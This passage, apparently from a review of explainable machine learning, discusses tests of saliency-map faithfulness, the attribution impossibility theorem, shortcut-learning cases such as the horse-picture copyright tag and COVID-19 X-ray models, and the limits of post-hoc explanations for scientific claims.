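Passing the weight-randomisation test proves even less, because it shows only that a saliency map depends on the weights somehow. A program that used the weights to seed a random-number generator, and then highlighted pixels at random, would pass easily. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier, found that randomising the weights changed the saliency maps a lot, and took this as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model uses.

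### Deleting features and retraining

Another way to test a saliency map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. But the network was not trained on images with missing pixels, so its accuracy may fall because the images are unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues deleted a random 90% of the pixels from pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a network's accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 64%. The damaged pictures still contained most of the information, and the first network had failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

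Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore includes the second step. They compute a saliency map for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. The better the map, the further the accuracy should fall. For comparison, they also delete pixels at random and with an edge filter. These are the results for a collection of food photographs when they deleted 90% of the pixels:

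| How they chose the pixels to delete | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| No deletion | 84.5% |
| At random | 68.4% |
| Edge filter | 69.6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.7% |
| Gradient | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.9% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to the gradient | 8.3% |

Deleting the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest reduced accuracy by less than four percentage points, while deleting random pixels reduced it by 16. At this level of deletion, the three basic methods also did worse than random selection on ImageNet and on a collection of bird photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared attributions from several noisy copies of the image, did far better. Hooker and colleagues couldn't fully explain its success, but they noticed that it tended to delete whole objects, whereas the basic methods' deletions were more scattered.

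ROAR has a serious weakness. Suppose a saliency map correctly shows that hospital model B relies on the scanner's mark. If someone deletes the mark from every scan and retrains, the new model may learn the lung signs instead and still classify 90 scans out of 100 correctly. Because accuracy hasn't fallen, ROAR would count the map as a failure even though it is faithful to model B.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one the map explains, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model. This seems reasonable, but it means a good score is much stronger evidence than a bad one.

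Other researchers have found problems with the scores. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, if a map picks out a bird exactly, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognize. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, finds that ROAR and a related benchmark have a persistent bias linked to how blurry the maps are. Researchers still used ROAR to rank methods in 2025, and some of those rankings may partly reflect blurriness.

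### Comparing several methods

Many practitioners run more than one explanation method and hope the results match. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same output, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

Almost all of them thought it pointless to compare the numbers directly, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They looked at whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures of agreement. The simplest is the share of the top k features that two explanations, A and B, have in common:

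$$\text{agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(A)\cap\text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

If two lists of five features share three, the agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank or sign, and the methods often disagreed on these too. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

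As the credit example showed, explanations can disagree without any of them being false. They can even differ in sign, because a feature can raise the output compared with a distant baseline even though a further increase in that feature would lower it. One data scientist described a refused loan for which one method gave bankruptcy a positive contribution and another a negative one, and concluded that only the first was compatible with trusting the model, but both could have been correct.

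Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that their explanations are faithful either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) introduced a way for developers to control the amount of disagreement, by training models so that different methods give more similar explanations. Once developers have trained a model for agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

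Using a single method doesn't settle which features matter most if the question is about the data rather than one particular model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (carry nearly the same information). The proof uses the Rashomon effect, in which equally good models rely on different features. If one model relies mostly on income and another mostly on savings, any fixed ranking that puts either feature above the other is wrong about one of the models.

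### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine what people can learn from a perfectly computed attribution. They consider the question users most often want answered, which is how the output would change if one feature changed somewhat. Someone refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a mark on the scan affects the diagnosis.

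The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

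The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that at least some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Under these conditions, models that behave in opposite ways can have the same attribution. In the following invented example, each model has one feature with a value of 2 and a baseline of 0.

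| Value of the feature | 0 (baseline) | 1 | 2 (actual input) | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of rising model | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Output of flat model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output of falling model | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the outputs follow straight lines between these points. Completeness then means the attribution must be 1 in all three cases, because the output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Someone who knows only this number can't tell whether increasing the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because it makes it possible to build such a case for a single feature without the others interfering.

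To state the theorem, suppose a user wants to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, such as "falling" and "rising". Let F₀ be the set of models with the first behaviour and F₁ the set with the second. The user has some rule, h, that takes the attribution Φ and gives the probability of answering "rising". Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the model belongs to F₀, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance when the model belongs to F₁:

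$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in F_0}\big[1-h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\big],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in F_1}h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))$$

Here x is the input, μ is the baseline, and inf means the lowest value over all models in the set. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for every such rule,

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}(h)$$

Tossing a coin achieves this limit, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. Always answering "rising" also achieves it, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee a better result.

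So a positive attribution doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that the feature has no effect, though both inferences are common. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on estimated survival. The criteria may have had no effect, but the Shapley values couldn't establish that.

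The main theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the models people actually train are easier to explain. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They then changed a feature slightly, ran the network again, and checked how well the attributions predicted the result. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

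The image results may be less damaging than they look, because Bilodeau and colleagues changed one pixel at a time, whereas people usually read a saliency map by region. The results for tabular data are harder to dismiss, because the features are the kind that borrowers and doctors ask about.

The theorem doesn't show that Shapley values are wrong about the gap from a baseline, which is what they are designed to explain. It also doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods recover the correct weights. The gradient is still reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input, because it depends only on the model's behaviour right at the input.

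### Conditions for an informative explanation

Günther and colleagues, whose theorem came up at the end of the last section, ask for less. An explanation doesn't have to answer any particular question about the model. It only has to be informative, which means that the functions sharing both the model's output and its explanation form a less complex set than those sharing only the output:

$$R_n(F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(F_{\text{predict}})$$

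Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels at n random points. By this standard, a faithful explanation can be useless. For example, a program that explains each output by repeating it is never wrong about the model, but it doesn't rule out any functions.

For rich classes of models, their results confirm the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues found and extend it to other methods, including the gradient. The gradient describes the model correctly at the input itself, but if there is no limit on how sharply the function can bend, the function may behave completely differently a tiny distance away.

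Günther and colleagues also find that gradients become informative if a person knows a limit on their size and a limit, β, on how fast they can change. The limit on size isn't enough by itself. Suppose the gradient is 2 and someone increases the feature by 0.1. The expected change in the output is 0.2, and the error is at most β × 0.1² / 2. If β is 1, the true change is between 0.195 and 0.205. If β is 100, it is anywhere between −0.3 and 0.7, so the user can't be sure whether the output will rise or fall. Günther and colleagues would call the gradient informative in both cases, because their definition covers only whether an explanation carries information. They leave the question of how much it carries to future work.

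An explanation can also be informative without any such limit if it covers a whole region. A counterfactual does this if it comes with a guarantee that no smaller change would reverse the decision, and an anchor does if it holds without exception. Ordinary software rarely guarantees either. Its search for a nearby counterfactual may miss a closer one, and many anchors allow some exceptions.

An assumption about the model that helps with one explanation method may not help with another. A limit on how quickly the model's output can change makes even an ordinary counterfactual informative, provided the user knows the exact output at the counterfactual. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still applies to SHAP and integrated gradients under the same kind of limit. Knowing that the model is a shallow decision tree does help with SHAP values, but someone who knows that much may be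 able to read the tree instead.

In practice, it is hard to establish that a condition holds. A user can't find β by looking at a gradient. If the developer vouches for the explanation in a region around the input, the user has to trust the developer, and outsiders find it hard to audit explanations afterwards. Developers can also build models that yield misleading explanations.

### Running the model again

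Anyone who can run the model has a simpler option, which is to change the feature and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes. The user tries n random values of the feature within a distance δ of its current value, and concludes that the model depends on the feature if the output changes enough in any of the runs. Let ε be the smallest change worth detecting and L the fastest rate at which the output can change. The test then never reports a dependence that isn't there, and its chance of detecting a real one is

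$$\mathrm{Sens}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With ε = 0.01, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, each run has at least a 40% chance of revealing the dependence, and five runs together have at least a 92% chance. The test requires knowing L, but it requires no theory about what the feature "contributed". Unlike an attribution, it becomes more reliable with every run.

Testing several features together takes many more runs of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on ten pixels of a watermark more than 90% of the time, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Nobody can test every combination of pixels in a scan, so a developer has to decide which ones to try first. A saliency map may suggest good candidates even when it is poor evidence that the model uses them.

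## How do explanations show that an accurate model has learned the wrong thing?

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, recounts that he had learned to read subtle expressions on the questioner's face, and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face. Counting his correct answers would never have revealed this; someone had to suspect that he was reading faces and then hide them. Machine-learning researchers now use his name for models that get the right output by relying on a shortcut, and they expose such models in much the same way, by suspecting a cue and then removing it.

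### Testing a suspicion

A developer who wants to check a model's hypothesis can proceed in five steps:

1. Explain some of the model's outputs and look for a feature that shouldn't matter.
2. State the suspicion as a claim that could turn out false, such as "this model outputs 'ill' because of the scanner's mark".
3. Change that feature in the input, leave everything else alone and run the model again.
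4. Use the claim to predict where the model will fail.
5. Check the prediction on data from another source.

The explanation only gives the developer a reason to suspect a feature, and the later steps test that suspicion. If the explanation is unfaithful, changing the feature will probably make no difference to the model's output, and the developer will have lost only a few hours. Oh defends post-hoc methods in science on similar grounds, arguing that they are valuable partly because they generate hypotheses that researchers can prove false.

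The third step can produce a number. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score for a feature s and a class j. They take inputs that lack the feature and that the model doesn't assign to class j, add the feature, and count how often the output changes to j:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{s,j}(f)=P\big[\,f(x+s)=j\ \big|\ f(x)\neq j\,\big]$$

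Here x + s is the input with the feature added. Hospital model B, which relies on the scanner's mark, scores 1 because adding the mark to any scan it classifies as healthy changes the output to "ill". Model A relies on the lungs and scores 0.

An edited image may also cause a model to make an error simply because it differs from the training images, as images with deleted pixels do. Developers can guard against this by testing the same edit on a second model and by checking that the output changes to the class they predicted, not just to any wrong answer.

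The last two steps are needed because a model can rely on a feature that remains a good guide wherever the model is used. A specific prediction makes a better test. Models often do somewhat worse on data from elsewhere for many reasons, so a small drop is weak evidence that the model relies on the mark. But if a hospital sent mostly healthy people to the scanner that leaves the mark, model B should do worse than chance there. Blurrier images or older patients wouldn't explain that result.

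### The tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers, a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small local patterns across a picture and passes the summary to a linear model. Their average precision on horse pictures (a score that rewards finding them and penalises false alarms) was almost the same, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

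Lapuschkin and colleagues explained the outputs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the model from the output, dividing the output score among the inputs of each layer until every pixel has a share. The resulting saliency maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and its rider, but some of the maps for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then looked through the collection and found similar tags on about 20% of the horse pictures. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

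Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited some pictures to test whether the tag mattered. When they removed it from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse". These results are as expected if the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag and the neural network did not.

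About four in five horse pictures have no tag, so this classifier must have recognised most of the horses in some other way. To find out how, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, which sorts the saliency maps for a whole class into groups of similar maps. A person can then inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. The horse pictures fell into four groups. In two of them, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, the maps highlighted the tag. In the third they highlighted a horse and rider, and in the fourth, wooden hurdles and other features of riding competitions.

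The hurdles may be nearly as much of a problem as the tag, since most horses outside the benchmark aren't at a show. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the classifier to miss horses in real-world pictures, which is plausible, but editing a few pictures can't establish how often it would happen. The maps also suggested that the classifier relied on water to recognize boats, and when given a picture of a shipwreck on dry land, it output "aeroplane".

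The grouping also revealed a fault in the neural network, which had looked like the sound one of the two models. The network accepts only square images, so the developers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already looked at saliency maps for all 20 classes, but they didn't recognise the evidence in them until the software grouped similar maps together.

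### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Researchers have reported models that can detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent models of this kind relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease and failed when tested in new hospitals.

DeGrave and colleagues based their suspicion on how other researchers had obtained the data, not on an explanation, according to the Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington. COVID-19 was new and X-rays of it were scarce, so developers had combined images of COVID-19 patients from one source with images of other people from another. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding. Anything that differs between the two sources, such as the scanner or the labelling, also predicts the diagnosis,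 so a model can score well by learning to recognise the source.

Training may even favour the shortcut under these conditions. If the mark in the two-hospital example had appeared on the scans of all 50 ill patients and no healthy ones, model B would have been right every time, making it more accurate than model A.

*Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, in Physics World, describes the audit by DeGrave and colleagues. They designed a model representative of those in dozens of studies, then varied it slightly to create hundreds of models, which classified thousands of X-rays. When they ran the models on new datasets, performance fell. This showed that something was wrong, but the fall could have had many causes. They then used explanation methods, which helped to identify the features the models were using as shortcuts.

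DeGrave and colleagues warn that even good results on data from elsewhere can't ensure that a model relies on medically relevant signs, because a shortcut may work at the new hospital too. If both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, for example, a model that recognises people lying down will do well at both. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists patient positioning and text annotations among the shortcuts in X-ray models. It notes that the problem isn't confined to COVID-19 and that more data doesn't necessarily solve it.

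Developers can also check the data before they train a model. For *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), researchers built "detectives", models that each respond to one candidate shortcut. They scored each detective by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image of a COVID-19 patient above a random image from the rest (0.5 is chance). In COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, image sharpness and contrast each predicted the diagnosis. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither shortcut.

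As with the sepia-toned pictures, a saliency map can't single out sharpness or contrast. The detectives can detect them, but only because someone thought to test for them.

### Underspecification

Models can learn shortcuts even without worst-case confounding. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. The idea is closely related to the Rashomon effect, but it concerns the developer's procedure, which doesn't determine which of the near-best models it returns.

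DeGrave and colleagues audited hundreds of models, presumably in part because a shortcut found in one model might not appear in a model from another training run. One person told Physics World that a developer could end up with "a whole range of models" because of randomness in training. A hospital that retrains its model on the same data therefore can't assume that last year's checks still apply.

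In underspecification, models A and B fit the data equally well, so a developer can train several models, run each on edited images and keep the one whose outputs don't depend on the mark. In worst-case confounding, B fits the data better, so training may never produce A, and the developer needs better data.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the third case, ordinary improvements to the data would not have helped. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

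The project also tried a system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The rule made no medical sense, but it matched the data because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

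Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if doctors sent them home, but only 5% die after intensive care. Among other patients, 10% die with the care they usually get. Hospital records contain only the 5% and 10% rates, because doctors sent none of the patients with asthma home. A model that fits the records perfectly therefore predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma. If a hospital uses the model to choose whom to send home, patients with asthma will be among the first chosen, and their risk of death will be 20%.

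No accuracy score would reveal this fault, because a more accurate model's predictions would be closer to 5%. Data from another hospital would probably contain the same pattern, since doctors there also treat asthma patients aggressively. The direct test would be to withhold intensive care from some asthma patients, but Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising care is usually unethical. People found the fault because they could read the rule and knew enough medicine to see that it couldn't be right.

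Relying on asthma differs from relying on a copyright tag because the model correctly predicts how patients fare under existing care. It goes wrong only when a hospital uses its output to change that care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to know how patients will fare under current treatment. It needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Whether a model has learned the wrong thing can therefore depend on what people do with its output.

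The project's researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The regression model had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They had no explanation of the neural networks and inferred that these had learned the pattern too, which is likely, since the data contained it. They could have checked by running a network with the asthma feature switched on and off, and Caruana and colleagues say that the problem could be fixed in the networks as well. The researchers worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive care and therefore appear to be at low risk.

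Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They trained a model that is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, plus terms for a few pairs of features:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to a scale on which the contributions add up. The model has one term for each of 46 features and 10 pairs of features, so a doctor can look at graphs of all 56 terms and delete or redraw any that seem dangerous. Being readable didn't make the model less accurate. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees.

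The model again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get earlier or more aggressive care, and would investigate before removing those terms from the model. Predicted risk was also lower for patients with no measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

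So reading a whole model can raise new suspicions. But these patterns all stood out because they contradicted what doctors believe. Readers would probably pass over a false pattern that agreed with medical opinion, even though it would be just as visible in the graphs.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Success stories like these are a biased sample, because researchers can only report the shortcuts they notice. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore planted shortcuts themselves and tested whether explanations would reveal them. They used X-rays of children's hands, from which a model estimates the stage of bone development, as well as knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. They altered the training images of a single class by adding a small hospital tag, adding a striped pattern or blurring the background.

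They called a model a shortcut model if its spurious score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every planted feature. They then compared saliency maps with a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Scores of 0.5 to 0.7 count as moderate. These are some of the results for the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
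|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model, tag in the image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut model, blur in the image: similarity to a map of the blurred area alone | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Normal model, tag in the image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| No tag in the image: similarity between the maps for shortcut and normal models | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

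The maps picked out the tag fairly well when the model relied on it, but they did poorly with the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps for normal models resembled a map of the tag slightly more than those for shortcut models did (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore very weak evidence by itself that the model relies on the tag, but it is a reason to edit the image and run the model again.

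The other explanations had a similar limitation, because the investigator had to know what to look for already or happen to pick the right image. When Adebayo and colleagues tested concept-based explanations for the tag, the stripes and the blur, the explanations revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur. They gave fewer false alarms than saliency maps, but the scores for medical concepts, such as the bones of the wrist, did not indicate that anything was wrong. Another method, which ranks the training images by their influence on an output, brought up images with the planted feature only if the investigator started from an image that also had it.

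Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
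|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning, and that only concepts were effective with one. This may be a little harsh, because even without a warning, people who saw saliency maps or concepts rated the shortcut model 3, while those with no explanation rated it 4. The people who saw saliency maps or concepts didn't mark down the normal model, so the explanations may have made them uneasy about the shortcut model in particular. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital whose staff felt neutral about a defective model might well install it. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both models equally, so they didn't help people tell the two apart.

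The horse tag, which Lapuschkin and colleagues found without having suspected it, differed in two ways from the shortcuts that these methods did so badly at revealing. First, it was common. It appeared on 20% of horse pictures, so someone who looks at the maps for ten random ones has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one with a tag. If it were on 1% of the pictures, the chance would be about 10%. Second, the tag was a distinct object in a corner, where it was easy to recognise as irrelevant. Grouping the maps for a whole class deals with the problem of rare shortcuts, because every image is included. It doesn't help if people can't interpret what the maps highlight, as with a slight blur.

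### Evidence that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the explanations contain more information than people get out of them. They also criticise the similarity measures. In a test with artificial explanations, ideal saliency maps scored nearly the same (0.991) as random noise (0.996) in the comparison between maps for shortcut and normal models. The low similarities in the last row of the hand X-ray results are hard to interpret for a related reason: two separately trained networks might have different maps even if neither relied on a shortcut.

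Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human investigator with a classifier. For each of three planted shortcuts (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell the two types apart using explanations from 70 models of each type, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60, where guessing would be right half the time.

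With integrated gradients, the classifier was 72% to 83% accurate on one collection of images and at least 98% accurate on the other. On the second collection, it was about as accurate even with images that lacked the shortcut and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues could see no sign in those maps that the model had learned the shortcut. The classifier was least accurate with concept-based explanations, at 57% to 74% across the two collections.

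These results show that a planted shortcut can leave traces throughout a model's explanations, but not that this method can find an unknown shortcut, because the classifier learned from 70 models with the same shortcut it was trained to detect. The images were also simple computer-generated shapes, and a model trained on real X-rays may differ from other models in many more ways. A developer could train such classifiers for tags, blur and other common shortcuts, but the first sign of any other shortcut may still be a fall in accuracy at another hospital.

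## Can explaining a model tell researchers something about the world?

Doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they already knew what asthma does to the lungs. But scientists often train models on questions that nobody can answer yet, then explain the models to look for the answer. For example, if a network can predict diabetes from slices of pancreas, it may be responding to a change in the tissue that pathologists have overlooked. A saliency map might show where that change is, but it describes the network rather than the disease the scientist wants to understand.

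### Two links in a chain

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, set out this inference as a chain with two links:

$$f \longleftarrow h \longleftarrow g$$

Here f is the phenomenon, meaning the true relation in the world. The trained model, h, approximates f, and the explanation, g, approximates h. Researchers can test the model's reliability by comparing its outputs with true outcomes, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model.

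But scientists usually want to make a claim about the structure of f. By structure, Oh and Jin mean how the phenomenon works: its causes, its mechanism and what would happen if something changed. Neither check uses information about this structure. A reliability test uses only outputs and outcomes, and a faithfulness test uses only the model. Oh and Jin conclude that no combination of the two can establish that h works as f does, however good the scores are. A more detailed explanation, such as a circuit, can't establish this either, because the extra detail is about the network.

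They develop the argument through three cases. The first is the COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues audited. Saliency maps highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. The models did rely on the letters. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters on a COVID-19 patient's X-ray with those on someone else's, the models' outputs changed much more than when they swapped equally large patches chosen at random. But the maps highlighted the letters in the same way as cloudy areas in the lungs. People could tell which of these was irrelevant only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for. The models' performance fell by about half at new hospitals, so in this case more data exposed the fault.

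The second case is a shortcut that works in every hospital researchers can test, such as the way ill patients lie for their X-rays. More data doesn't help here, because adding another hospital either breaks the link between posture and illness, which turns this into the first case, or leaves a model that relies on posture as accurate as one that relies on signs of disease. A single patient who was ill but lay as healthy patients do would distinguish the two models, but researchers find no such patient. They would have to edit an image, or find a ward where staff position everyone the same way. Both require knowing something about the phenomenon beforehand.

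### A perfect model with a perfect explanation

The third case has no confounding, and the model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. Suppose each guest who arrives at a party shakes hands with everyone already there. One model counts the handshakes arrival by arrival, so for five guests it computes 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. Another multiplies the number of guests by one less than that number and halves the result, which gives 5 × 4 / 2 = 10. The two models agree for any number of guests, and an engineer could describe both with perfect faithfulness. But only the first matches how the handshakes actually happen, as guests arrive one by one.

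A researcher who knew nothing about parties and had only one of these models couldn't tell which kind it was. If she had the first kind, a faithful explanation would give her a true belief about how the handshakes come about. Oh and Jin deny that this belief would count as knowledge, because she would have had equally good grounds for a false belief if she had been given the second kind.

The argument is convincing for mechanisms but seems weaker for claims about what would happen if something changed, because both models correctly predict that a sixth guest would add five handshakes. If a model is right about every input, including inputs that people have deliberately altered, researchers can use its outputs to answer such questions whatever goes on inside it. However, ordinary records can't establish that a model is this reliable. A model that matched the pneumonia records perfectly would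 still have been wrong about patients with asthma if doctors had sent them home. To find out whether a model is right about deliberate changes, someone has to get evidence from outside the chain by making some of those changes in the world.

Developers can build known causes into a model, so that training can only find functions with the right structure. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model may describe the world. But researchers don't discover that structure by explaining the model, because the developers assumed it. Below the level of detail that the developers specified, training can still produce any mechanism that fits the data.

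### How-possibly and how-actually claims

Oh and Jin still see a use for explaining models in science, based on a distinction they credit to the philosopher Emily Sullivan. A how-possibly claim describes a way a phenomenon might come about ("fat cells close to the insulin-producing tissue may contribute to diabetes"), while a how-actually claim states that it does come about that way. Explaining a model can suggest how-possibly claims for researchers to investigate, but reliability and faithfulness can't justify a how-actually claim by themselves.

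Sullivan's own account is fairly optimistic about black boxes. As Oh summarises it, the main limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target, rather than ignorance of the model's inner workings. Suppose one model detects pneumonia, another predicts who will develop depression, and each gives a faithful saliency map that highlights the same cloudy patch of lung. Doctors have plenty of independent evidence that such patches accompany infection but none linking them to later depression, so the second map at best suggests a possibility. In Sullivan's view, such evidence turns a how-possibly explanation into a how-actually one.

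In later work, Sullivan argues that a model can be useful to science without resembling its target, as long as researchers have a justified way of translating facts about the model into claims about the world. Oh and Jin think this supports their case, because the justification has to come from something other than the model's accuracy.

According to Juan Durán's computational reliabilism, people can be justified in believing an output they can't trace if the process that produced it is reliable. The grounds for judging a process reliable include how well people designed and maintain the algorithm, whether it implements accepted scientific theory, and whether experts and the wider scientific community have assessed and accepted it. Oh and Jin agree about predictions. Someone with either handshake model can justifiably believe that five guests produce ten handshakes. Oh and Jin disagree only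 if someone uses the same record of success to support a claim about mechanism.

Oh's earlier paper extends Durán's reasoning to explanation methods. Scientists often learn from models they know to be false in some respects, and Oh thinks a post-hoc explanation can be useful in the same way, provided researchers are open about its limits. Researchers then gain insight by moving back and forth between the model's behaviour, the explanations, existing knowledge of the subject and empirical tests.

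The comparison with deliberate simplification is limited because a physicist who ignores friction knows what she has left out and can put it back. Someone looking at a saliency map usually doesn't know where it departs from the network, as the tests of faithfulness showed. This is a serious problem for researchers who treat the map as a finding. It matters much less if they treat it as a suggestion, because they can test it against the world and reject it if it is wrong.

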